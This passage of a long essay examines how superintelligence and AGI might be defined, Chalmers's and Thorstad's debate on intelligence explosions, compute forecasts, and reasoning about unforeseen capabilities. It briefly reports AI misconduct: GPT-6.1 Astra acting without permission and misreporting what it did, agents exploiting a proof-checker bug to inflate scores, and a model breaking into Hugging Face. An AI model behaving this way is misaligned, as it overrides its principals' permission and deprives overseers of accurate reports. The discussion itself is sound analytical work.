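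They also mention a related test by other researchers in which people did no better than Q-learning, a simple algorithm from 1989. They suspect that the test's random patterns suited algorithms better than humans. That is probably right, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a scale to define "superhuman", because people can score no higher than software that nobody would call intelligent when the test is built from very small environments with random rules.

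### Whether a rough continuum is enough

Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, reply that they don't use the score literally. They need only the idea that intelligence comes in degrees, with AGI some way up and superintelligence much further up, and they see no need to fix exact thresholds. People similarly discuss hills and mountains without agreeing on the height that separates them.

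This deals with vague boundaries, but not with the problem that the choice of reference machine can change how agents rank. In the toy case, changing the machine swaps the ranks of A and B.

Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of machine could matter in practice. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could limit the score to tasks of current and future human interest, or give those tasks more weight. This seems to me the more promising part of their reply, though the score was attractive because it did not depend on what people care about, and this change gives that up.

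The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to Legg and Hutter's weights. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and they note that people differ enormously over what "simple" means. Legg and Hutter can correctly answer that an infinite list of environments must have unequal weights, but that doesn't justify the particular weights they chose.

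Scores on Legg and Hutter's measure also depend heavily on how it weights different problems. Under the "no free lunch" theorems, all methods do equally well when averaged evenly over every possible problem. Legg and Hutter avoid this result because their average is uneven, so any difference in score between a genius and a fool comes partly from the weighting.

### One number or a profile

Some agents can be ranked without choosing weights. If a third agent, C, earns 0.95, 0.5 and 0.95 in the toy case, it beats both A and B in all three environments, so it comes first on any reference machine. Mathematicians say that C *dominates* the other two. A and B each win in at least one environment, so their order depends on the weights.

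*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the economics of firms, defines an AI as superintelligent if it dominates the "convex hull" of human capabilities, meaning every human profile of abilities and every blend of such profiles. This definition avoids having to decide how much one ability is worth relative to another, but a single weakness disqualifies a system, even if the task is trivial.

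Dominance also requires a limited list of tasks. Leike and Hutter prove that over all computable environments, no agent dominates any other, even one that does nothing. Wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards the first one's choice forever and punishes the second's. Dominitz and Manski describe the same situation in decision theory, where nearly everyone agrees on discarding dominated options but there is no single best way to choose among the rest.

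How much this matters for real AI depends on how uneven the systems' abilities are. A single scale works surprisingly well for comparing language models with one another. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks and found that a single weighted average captured 79.4% of the variation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives a typical figure of 40–60% for human cognitive tests, where psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence.

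These numbers are less impressive than they look. About half of the variation in Zhu's main factor is associated with release date, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Benchmarks may also overlap. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models, and interprets this partly as a sign that many benchmarks test the same thing.

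The single number also misses real differences. Zhu predicted a model's result on an unseen benchmark slightly better from several factors than from one, but only with linear methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models on a single scale, cites an analysis that found a second dimension called "Claudiness". Models high on it are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a combination then common in Anthropic's Claude models. Krakauer found that the main factor's share fell from 92% to 64% after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The 64% figure is based on four models, so I wouldn't rely on it much.

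Even a scale that ranked AI models perfectly would not show where people belong on it. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that AI systems differ in overall ability but have similar strengths and weaknesses. They are strong in factual memory and language, and weak in planning and in keeping track of objects that are out of sight. If one model scores 40, 30 and 10 on three tasks and a later one scores 80, 60 and 20, every score has doubled, so one number describes the progress. A person who scores 50 on all three does not fit on that scale. They beat the earlier model at everything, but lose to the later one on two tasks and win easily on the third.

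Some researchers conclude that AI should no longer be measured against humans. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because there is no standard set of tasks and no agreed way to combine abilities. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring how quickly a system learns important new tasks, including ones outside the human range. But someone still has to decide which tasks are important, so the problem of how to weight them remains.

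### What is left of "super"

"Super" can have a definite meaning without a universal scale. A system that beats people at every task on a stated list is superhuman on that list, however the tasks are weighted. Bostrom's definition is slightly weaker because "virtually all domains" permits exceptions, and someone could in principle weight those exceptions heavily enough for people to score higher overall.

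How much weight the exceptions need to put people ahead overall depends on the machine's lead on the other tasks. Suppose a machine scores 0.9 on most tasks and zero on a few, while people score 0.5 on all of them. The machine stays ahead overall unless those few tasks carry more than 44% of the total weight. Few people would give cryptic crosswords that much weight, though some might give it to carrying out a plan over several months. If the machine scores only 0.55 on its good tasks, exceptions worth just over 9% are enough to put people ahead.

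The vague words in Bostrom's definition are therefore more useful than they look. A system that *greatly* exceeds people in *virtually all* domains of interest will outscore them under almost any reasonable weighting of tasks. If a system has only a narrow lead, or a serious gap in its abilities, calling it "superhuman" means little until someone specifies the tasks and how much each one counts.

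## How superintelligence is related to AGI

Superintelligence could be a kind of AGI, a stage that comes after AGI, or something people reach without ever building an AGI. Which of these is right depends largely on what AGI means, and companies and researchers define the term quite differently. Whether an AGI would lead to superintelligence is a separate, empirical question that depends on how hard AI research gets and how much of it machines can do.

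### Definitions and tests of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, compare this with Google DeepMind's definition, AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and with a remark by Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman that people often expect AGI to match humans at *all* tasks. The difference between "most" and "all" is larger than it looks, because a system that falls short of humans at a single task fails the stricter standard.

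OpenAI and Microsoft also had a legal definition of AGI. According to leaked documents that Fletcher and Khan discuss, OpenAI could not declare AGI until its technology had generated $100 billion in profits. The threshold mattered because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's work did not extend to AGI. Because this definition depends on profit rather than capability, it could include a sufficiently profitable shopping assistant and exclude a highly intelligent system that lost money.

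Researchers disagree mostly about which humans to use as the standard. Genewein and colleagues use the median person. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) objects that people differ too much for there to be one "human level". He defines "full" AGI as a system that performs essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as the top human experts, and reserves "superintelligence" for anything beyond that. No person has ever met his standard for AGI. If "humans" in Bostrom's definition means ordinary people, a "full" AGI would probably be a superintelligence already.

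*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in October 2025, compares a system with a well-educated adult in ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the score. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories. A system that scores zero for that ability cannot get above 90% overall, however good it is at the rest. The score is also capped at human level, so it can show that a system has caught up with people but not how far it has passed them.

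These differences became public on 3 September 2026, when Greg Brockman ended OpenAI's press briefing for GPT-6 Astra by welcoming his audience to the age of AGI. Astra had just set a record on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar video games with no instructions. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the test, called the result significant progress but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

A player scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3 by winning every game as efficiently as people do. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, more than double the previous record of 30.2%. It scored 99.9% with a different effort setting and software that also kept its reasoning from one step to the next. A sceptic could cite the lower score and Brockman the higher one for the same model.

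Infobae suggests that Brockman meant AI that does well-specified work under supervision, while the doubters meant AI that an employer could trust to work unsupervised. There is good evidence for the supervised kind. In OpenAI's GDPval test, judges compare finished work by AI with that of experienced professionals in 44 occupations, without knowing which is which. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 was winning or tying 70.9% of the comparisons.

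Letting AI work unsupervised has gone less well. On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because in tests it sometimes went ahead without asking permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. A model that goes ahead without asking is, if anything, too autonomous. It lacks reliability, and the charter's definition doesn't help much with such a case because it leaves reliability out.

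### Four ways the two could be related

Superintelligence is a kind of AGI if AGI is defined only by a minimum level of capability, as in Google DeepMind's "at least as capable as humans". OpenAI's charter sets a minimum but also requires autonomy, so a vastly superhuman system that only answered questions would be a superintelligence but not an AGI.

*Superintelligence is a later stage than AGI.* This fits how Genewein and colleagues use the terms. They describe an AGI as roughly as intelligent as one median human, and a superintelligence as far more intelligent than that. A superintelligence can also be a kind of AGI, just as a centenarian is still an adult.

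*The two arrive together.* AI systems are much better at some things than others. If an AGI must match people at everything, a system won't qualify until its weakest ability reaches human level, and by then its other abilities may be far beyond ours. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 more than double GPT-4's total score, but still zero for storing memories. If that were the last gap, the system that closed it might meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as soon as it became an AGI.

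This argument requires a strict definition of AGI and an AGI with few weaknesses. If AGI requires human-level performance at only "most" tasks, a system could qualify while performing very poorly at a third of them. A system that had just reached human level in memory, long-term planning and reliability would have at least three abilities that were not superhuman, which may be too many exceptions to "virtually all". Genewein and colleagues accept a weaker claim, that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, but such a system would still fall short of their bar of outperforming tens of thousands of experts.

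In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler argued that superintelligence could exist without AGI. He imagined a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do almost anything people wanted, without any single system having general abilities and long-term goals of its own. This would be an example of what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence.

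Drexler's collection is an AGI by Google DeepMind's definition if the whole collection counts as one system, but it contains no AGI if an AGI has to be a single agent. Since 2019, companies have moved away from the approach he described and now train one general model for many jobs. Genewein and colleagues observe that the "specialists" in today's groups of AI agents are often the same general model with different instructions.

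### From human level to superintelligence

I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion. Such a machine would be better than people at designing machines, so it could design a better machine than people can. Since people designed it, it could design a machine better than itself. Its successor could do the same, and so on.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turns this into an argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

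1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise makes an exception for "defeaters", his term for disasters, unwillingness or deliberate prevention that keep capable systems from building better ones.

Chalmers gives two main arguments for expecting human-level AI. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy its workings in software. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but as of 2026 people disagree about whether it already exists.

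The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an *extendible* method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain in software might not be extendible either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible. Larger and better training runs have kept producing more capable models, which so far supports Chalmers's view.

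The step to superintelligence is the hardest to defend. It relies on Chalmers's *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 50th will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so that the total improvement never exceeds about 21% even if the gains continue forever.

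Chalmers points out that the argument for an intelligence explosion needs only an ability that helps create systems with more of that ability, such as programming, and other abilities that improve along with it. It doesn't need a general measure of intelligence, and the process could start below human level. A system that was excellent at AI research and poor at everything else might therefore set off an intelligence explosion before anyone had built an AGI.

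Some versions of the argument add increases in computing speed. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of research, and AIs running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physics rules this out but thinks the process could still go a long way before it hit a physical limit.

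*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) works out when growth over successive AI generations becomes infinite in a finite time, which is the mathematical meaning of "singularity". The time between generations has to shrink towards zero quickly enough, and the gains have to add up without limit. If every generation needs a training run of at least a week, there is no singularity, however large the improvements are. But superintelligence doesn't require a singularity. At 10% growth a week, a hundredfold increase would take less than a year.

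### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) is willing to assume that machines could approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their growth would stay fast long enough for them to far exceed it. He notes that many things grow explosively for a while, including the world's population, which a well-known 1960 model predicted would become infinite in 2026.

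He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders haven't provided it. His other four objections are reasons to expect growth to slow.

Good ideas get harder to find over time. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Thorstad argues that researchers find the easy ideas first, and that replacing human researchers with machines would not replenish the easy ones.

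One slow step can also hold up everything else. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Building chip factories and power stations is likely to be one of the slow steps.

Physical limits also leave little room to shrink transistors further, since the smallest are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

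Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in playing strength.

The chess example is weaker than it looks because it depends on the rating scale. Gaining 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating the same opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had already noted that a change of scale can make his argument succeed or fail. Neither side has shown that its scale is the right one for measuring the ability to design AI.

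Thorstad's direct criticism of Chalmers is stronger. Chalmers supports proportionality by arguing that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing much. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available, and that some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

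In *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson reply to these objections by distinguishing a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying. This seems a fair answer to the demand for extraordinary evidence. Thorstad argues against a long period of accelerating growth, but AI could become superintelligent through a short burst or through decades of slower growth.

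### Does research get harder faster than the workforce grows?

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the strong version with a mathematical model. Economists have a standard way of describing the contest between harder problems and more researchers. With AI software as the technology, it looks like this:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the efficiency of AI software.
- R is the amount of research effort.
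- λ (lambda) measures how much additional effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.
- δ (delta) is a constant.

Suppose AIs do all the research, on a fixed number of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the ratio λ/β the "returns to research", or r.

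If r is 1.2, doubling the research effort eventually makes the software about 2.3 times as efficient. That more than doubles the number of AI researchers, so the next round of improvement is bigger. If r is 0.8, the software becomes only about 1.7 times as efficient, and each round is smaller than the last. Research gets harder in both cases, so the growing difficulty that Thorstad illustrates with a fishing pond doesn't by itself rule out an intelligence explosion.

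r is difficult to measure, particularly for frontier AI. One estimate from the online discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity* gives a 90% range of 0.82 to 2.42 for one area of software. A value at the low end would mean no intelligence explosion, while a value at the high end would mean a fast one.

The formula also assumes that AIs can do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops this assumption and shows that the share of tasks only humans can do then limits how fast research capacity can grow. An explosion is still possible, but only if that share keeps shrinking quickly enough. This makes Thorstad's point about slow steps more precise, because a bottleneck that keeps shrinking may not stop the process.

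Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, is more pessimistic about self-improvement. In his model, if the difficulty of improving a system rises in proportion to its intelligence, growth eventually becomes linear. He also argues that a system can't make itself much better at prediction just by rewriting its code, because its calculations can't be more than perfectly accurate or run faster than its hardware allows, and better data has to come from outside.

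These limits are real, but Benthall doesn't show that AI systems are close to them. Linear growth would eventually pass any level of intelligence, so his model is an argument against an intelligence explosion rather than against superintelligence.

### How much AI research machines already do

AI already speeds up AI research somewhat, for example by making coding faster, as Genewein and colleagues point out. It also helps design chips and search for better neural networks. These are weak forms of self-improvement because people still direct the work.

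How much more work AI could take over depends partly on how reliable it has to be. In May 2026, according to Infobae, the best model that METR could measure with confidence succeeded half the time on technical tasks that would take an expert about twelve hours. It succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of 70 minutes or less. If AI did half of all research work instantly, research would go only twice as fast, because people would still have to do the other half. Even fully automated researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

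### Ten billion times more computing

Genewein and colleagues treat self-improvement as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with scaling up current methods, finding new ones, and combining many AGIs into a group. All four could happen at once. Only scaling has enough of a track record for anyone to fit a forecast to it.

*Effective compute* counts better algorithms as if they were additional hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth by multiplying three yearly trends. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold.

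1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

With the yearly growth factor rounded down to 10, ten years of growth would give 10^10, or ten billion, times today's effective compute. For every copy of an AI that companies can run now, they could then run more copies than there are people on Earth. Small differences in the yearly rate compound over a decade, so without the rounding the multiple would be about 32 billion.

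The spending trend is the least likely to last. If spending grew 2.5-fold every year for ten years, it would end up about 9,500 times as high. Starting from $100 billion a year, which is less than the industry already invests, it would reach about $950 trillion a year. Aguirre puts the output of the world economy at about $100 trillion. The full ten-billion-fold increase is therefore out of reach unless AI makes the world many times richer.

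In a more cautious calculation, Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a given AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year even without any growth in spending. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) projects that the largest training runs will have about 10,000 times more computing and 1,000 times better algorithms before the trends hit their limits. Together, these amount to a ten-million-fold increase over a decade, or about fivefold a year.

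More effective compute doesn't translate directly into more intelligence. Genewein and colleagues say that exponential growth in compute could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in capabilities. Developers may also run short of good text to train on later this decade. They can use AI to generate more training data, which has worked very well in games, where a program can play against itself and the result of each game provides feedback. But models trained carelessly on their own output can get worse.

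### Many copies of a human-level system

Even if individual systems stopped improving at human level, more computing power would allow more of them to run. The DeepMind definition compares a system with a large group of experts, so enough copies of a program only as good as one expert could together meet that definition.

Such a group could also grow much faster than any human profession. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining the pace of progress in computer chips takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a company could have 18 times as many AI researchers in about fifteen months. The company could also coordinate them in ways no human organisation can, since an AI chief executive could more or less talk to every employee at once.

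This argument assumes that each copy is as good as a human expert, but Genewein and colleagues define AGI as matching a median human. Twenty thousand people of median ability could not do the work of a good physics department. The argument works better for the AGI they actually expect, which would be far above the median at many tasks from the start.

It is also unclear whether a thousand copies of one researcher are worth a thousand different researchers. In the discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, one author imagined a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented engineer. He thought copies of Ava could well be worth more than new recruits, because a company that keeps hiring has to take less and less talented people. A commenter replied that a company staffed only by Avas would have all of her blind spots and nobody to point them out.

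Copying an AGI would probably help most with problems that can be divided into many parts, such as searching for software bugs or testing possible drugs. It would help less with work such as writing novels, where one exceptional mind may do better than any group.

### The abstraction barrier and other obstacles

Current methods may also be unable to produce a single system that is much more intelligent than people. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, has proposed an "abstraction barrier". AI systems learn mainly from human writing, so they pick up concepts that people have already worked out, such as force and gravity. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover fundamentally new concepts, because doing so requires connecting symbols to the physical world, which only a being with experiences can do.

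The report illustrates this with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on an equally large amount of text that contained only the science known before Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to come up with general relativity. If Lerchner is right, AI might quickly match human knowledge and then slow down, since further progress would have to wait for experiments.

The thought experiment doesn't fully support Lerchner's claim. No person with only pre-Newtonian books would have come up with general relativity either. Developing the theory took more than two centuries of observation and argument after Newton, and the imaginary model has no telescopes or colleagues. A fairer test would give the model both, along with plenty of time. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier might limit individual systems but not groups of them.

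Recent AI proofs show that AI can solve problems that defeated human specialists, but they don't settle the matter, because people had already stated those problems using existing concepts. Better evidence against the barrier would be an AI that introduced a new concept that scientists then found they needed. New methods, such as systems that learn by acting in the physical world, might get around the barrier, but Genewein and colleagues consider such breakthroughs nearly impossible to predict.

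Self-improving systems also need a reliable way to tell whether they have improved. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Without further checks, the experimenters would have seen scores rise even though the mathematics had not improved.

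People could also decide to slow AI down, through laws such as the proposed ban on superintelligence or in response to a serious accident. Genewein and colleagues think this is plausible, but they expect competition between companies and between countries to create strong pressure against slowing down.

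## What it means for capabilities to be unforeseen

People often say that the capabilities of a superintelligence are largely unforeseen. They may mean that nobody knows when a capability will arrive, that nobody knows how strong it will be, that people thought it unlikely, or that nobody had a concept of it. A forecaster can be ignorant in one of these ways but not in the others.

A capability is unforeseen in the mildest sense when people can name it but don't know when it will arrive. Vernor Vinge gave 2023 as the date for superhuman intelligence. In October 2026, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said that superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. Both had roughly the same thing in mind.

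People can also foresee a capability without knowing how strong it will be. Turner named persuasion as one of the abilities that would matter most in an AI that might not do what people want. AI can already talk people into some things. Nobody knows how far a superintelligence would surpass a gifted salesman, because persuasion might leave little room for improvement, as spelling does, or a lot, as mathematics does.

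GPT-6 Astra's skill with other models' weights is probably an example of a capability that was unforeseen because it seemed unlikely. Weights are the long lists of numbers that training produces, and even specialists can't understand much by reading them. In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators reported that Astra had worked out, from the weights alone, that another model had been trained to play Pong. It also fixed a bug in a small language model by changing the weights, which raised that model's score on a maths test sixfold, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. The idea of machines improving machines goes back at least to I. J. Good, but few people would have expected a language model to do it this way. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, suspects that Astra could do it only because its training covered earlier human experiments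 of the same kind. Someone who knew the training data might have considered the skill much more likely.

*Unawareness* means having no concept of a possibility, and so not assigning it any probability. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that let users gain powers they shouldn't have. Good could not have assigned this even a low probability in 1965, because Linux didn't exist until 1991. But he could easily have predicted that machines would find mistakes in programs, so whether he was unaware of this capability depends on how specifically we describe it.

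In the strict sense, a capability is unforeseen only if people thought it unlikely or had no concept of it. An emergent ability is one that larger models have but that smaller models' scores did not predict, and it could be unforeseen in either of these ways.

### Unforeseen and unforeseeable

Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, when some people thought imported coal was a viable alternative. Scientists had already worked out that human activity might warm the climate, but few people knew this until the 1970s. Steele and Stefánsson point out in *Beyond Uncertainty*, a book on reasoning about unknown possibilities, that the Icelandic decision-makers therefore missed one of the best reasons for their choice. A well-informed friend could have told them about global warming, but in 1850 nobody knew about electrons, so no friend could have told anyone about them.

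Calling a capability *unforeseeable* is a much stronger claim than calling it unforeseen, because it implies that nobody could have discovered it beforehand by asking around, thinking harder or running a test. Astra's skill with weights was not unforeseeable, because people discovered it by trying it. Even a long list of past surprises doesn't show that forecasters could not have predicted them.

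Steele and Stefánsson use the term "limited awareness" for both cases and for ordinary absent-mindedness. This suits their purpose, since a person who has to decide today faces the same difficulty whatever the reason for their limited awareness. But the reason matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to spend money on better forecasts.

An unforeseen capability also differs from unforeseen behaviour. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, people already knew that AI models could hack, but they were surprised that this one hacked a real company. In Astra's work on weights, the model did roughly what the researchers wanted, and they were surprised that it could. Someone can even be sure of a capability and still be unable to predict the behaviour, which is known as Vingean uncertainty. For example, a weak chess player expects to lose to a grandmaster without knowing any of the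 moves the grandmaster will play.

### Why probability needs a list

Ordinary probability theory requires a complete list of possible outcomes, because their probabilities have to add up to 1. A bookmaker setting probabilities for a race, for example, needs to know all the runners. When new evidence comes in, the standard Bayesian rule is to remove the possibilities that the evidence rules out and scale up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1 again.

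That procedure can only shorten the list. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, object that experience lengthens it, because people keep discovering possibilities they had never considered.

A possibility assigned a probability of zero is also a problem, because scaling up zero gives zero. In Karni and Vierø's example, a Newtonian physicist could describe an experiment in which light from a moving torch travels no faster than light from a stationary one, but would have given that result a probability of zero. Syphilis is a different kind of example, because Europeans before Columbus could not have listed it among the risks of sex. They knew about venereal disease, but Europeans first encountered syphilis after his voyages.

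Karni and Vierø build the list from actions and their possible consequences. Each entry specifies the consequence of every available action. With two actions and two possible consequences, there are 2 × 2 = 4 entries. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3 × 3 = 9. Discovering a third action instead splits each of the four old entries in two, which makes eight. Philosophers call adding new entries *expansion* and splitting old ones *refinement*. A single discovery of either kind can at least double the number of entries a forecaster has to consider.

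### What "something else" can do

The obvious remedy is to add an entry for "something else", which philosophers call a *catch-all*. This entry lets a forecaster admit that the list may be incomplete while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1, and it can also change a decision.

Steele and Stefánsson discuss a plan to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Suppose a government rates the possible outcomes on a scale where doing nothing is 0. It gives an 80% chance to the outcomes it can describe, which have an average value of 10, and a 20% chance to side effects nobody has thought of, which it values at −50.

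0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2

The government should not alter the sky, even if every outcome it can describe favours the plan. Karni and Vierø (2016) developed a formal basis for this reasoning, in which people assign values to consequences they can't imagine and that may not exist.

The weakness is that −50 is more or less a guess. An optimist about the unknown effects could write +50 instead and get a total of 18, which is higher than the described outcomes would give on their own. People can use the same method to argue for halting superintelligence or for rushing to build it.

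A catch-all such as "something else" is also hard to test against evidence, because nobody can say how likely the evidence would be if it were true. It gives engineers nothing specific to prepare for, either.

Steele and Stefánsson add that nobody can make sense of a catch-all for every other way the world might be, because defining it would require a complete list of possibilities, which people lack. They allow a narrower catch-all for whatever a person suspects they have left out, though someone who doesn't suspect any omissions won't have one.

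They do find one constraint on people who expect to learn of new possibilities. If a forecaster thinks a year of discoveries is equally likely to leave her 90% or 50% confident that AI will soon run its own research, she should be 70% confident today. This assumes that the year won't change how well she reasons. A forecaster who expects every new model to make superintelligence look closer should already think that it is closer.

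### Reverse Bayesianism

When someone discovers a new possibility, they have to give it some probability, which must come from the possibilities they already knew about. Karni and Vierø propose reducing all the old probabilities by the same proportion, so that the ratios between them stay the same.

Suppose a new model does surprisingly well on a maths test. An engineer can think of two explanations: the model saw the questions during training (A), or it has become better at reasoning (B). She considers A twice as likely as B. A colleague then suggests that the model may have exploited a bug in the program that marks the answers (C), which had never occurred to her. She gives C a probability of 0.4. She must then divide the remaining 0.6 between A and B in the same 2 to 1 ratio, so A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.2.

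| | A: saw the questions | B: reasons better | C: exploited a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the colleague speaks | 2/3 | 1/3 | Not on the list |
| After | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| If she later rules out the bug | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The bottom row shows the reason for the name. When she rules out C by the ordinary Bayesian rule, she returns to where she started, so adding C was the same step in reverse.

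The rule leaves the probability of C up to her. She chose 0.4, but she could have chosen 0.1, which would leave 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. In *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out that the rule doesn't fully determine the new probabilities, and they propose an extra assumption to narrow them down. This is a serious gap for forecasts about superintelligence, because the probability of the new possibility is often what people most want to know.

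In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson object that discovering a new possibility can also change the relative odds of the old ones. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late, and he decides that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests something he hadn't considered, that the two may be planning a surprise party for him. The suggestion raises the odds that they are simply on good terms rather than having an affair.

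Splitting an old possibility can have the same effect. Suppose a cinema is showing a foreign-language film that is either a thriller or a comedy, and a customer thinks the two equally likely. She then realises that the language might be easy or difficult. She is 80% sure that it will be easy, because she thinks the owner is simple-minded. If 70% of the easy films and 20% of the difficult ones are thrillers, the probability of a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6.

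A defender could reply that the person in these stories first becomes aware of a possibility, with the old odds intact, and then learns something from it that changes those odds. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because no new evidence arrives at the second step. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates two different stages. People first have to revise their picture of what is possible, and only then can a rule such as reverse Bayesianism extend their probabilities to the revised picture.

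The rule seems fine when the discovery has no bearing on the old options, but it may have some bearing even in the maths test. A possible bug in the marking program might suggest that the people who built the test were careless and so more likely to let the questions leak, in which case A should become more likely relative to B. With AI in general, the old odds will often have to change. Someone who had thought people were twice as likely as machines to be leading AI research in 2030 should probably revise those odds after hearing what Astra can do with weights.

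### Ideas that past scientists lacked

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford summarises his argument that scientists regularly lack the concept they need. When Aristotle's account of motion was dominant, the available evidence also supported the later accounts of Descartes and Newton, but nobody had thought of them yet. Descartes's account, and then Newton's, also had unconceived rivals that fit the evidence of the time. Stanford concludes that the same is probably true of today's best theories.

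His more detailed examples come from biology. Darwin thought that parents' features directly caused the similar features of their children. According to *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011), Darwin did not consider that something else, which we now call genetic material, might cause both. Choosing the best theory by eliminating the others works only if the right one is among the candidates.

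Critics reply that Stanford's evidence is about a few individuals. Other biologists fairly quickly filled the gaps that Darwin left, and science now has far more people looking. Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the chance of an overlooked rival depends on how the scientific community works and how long a theory has been around. Ruhmkorff objects that Stanford drew his cases from theories that later scientists replaced. Such theories will nearly always turn out to have had an unconceived rival, so they can't show how common these rivals are among theories that last.

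The same bias affects discussions of AI. People remember the capabilities that surprised them and forget the ones that arrived roughly as expected, so a list of surprises is poor evidence of how much forecasters fail to predict.

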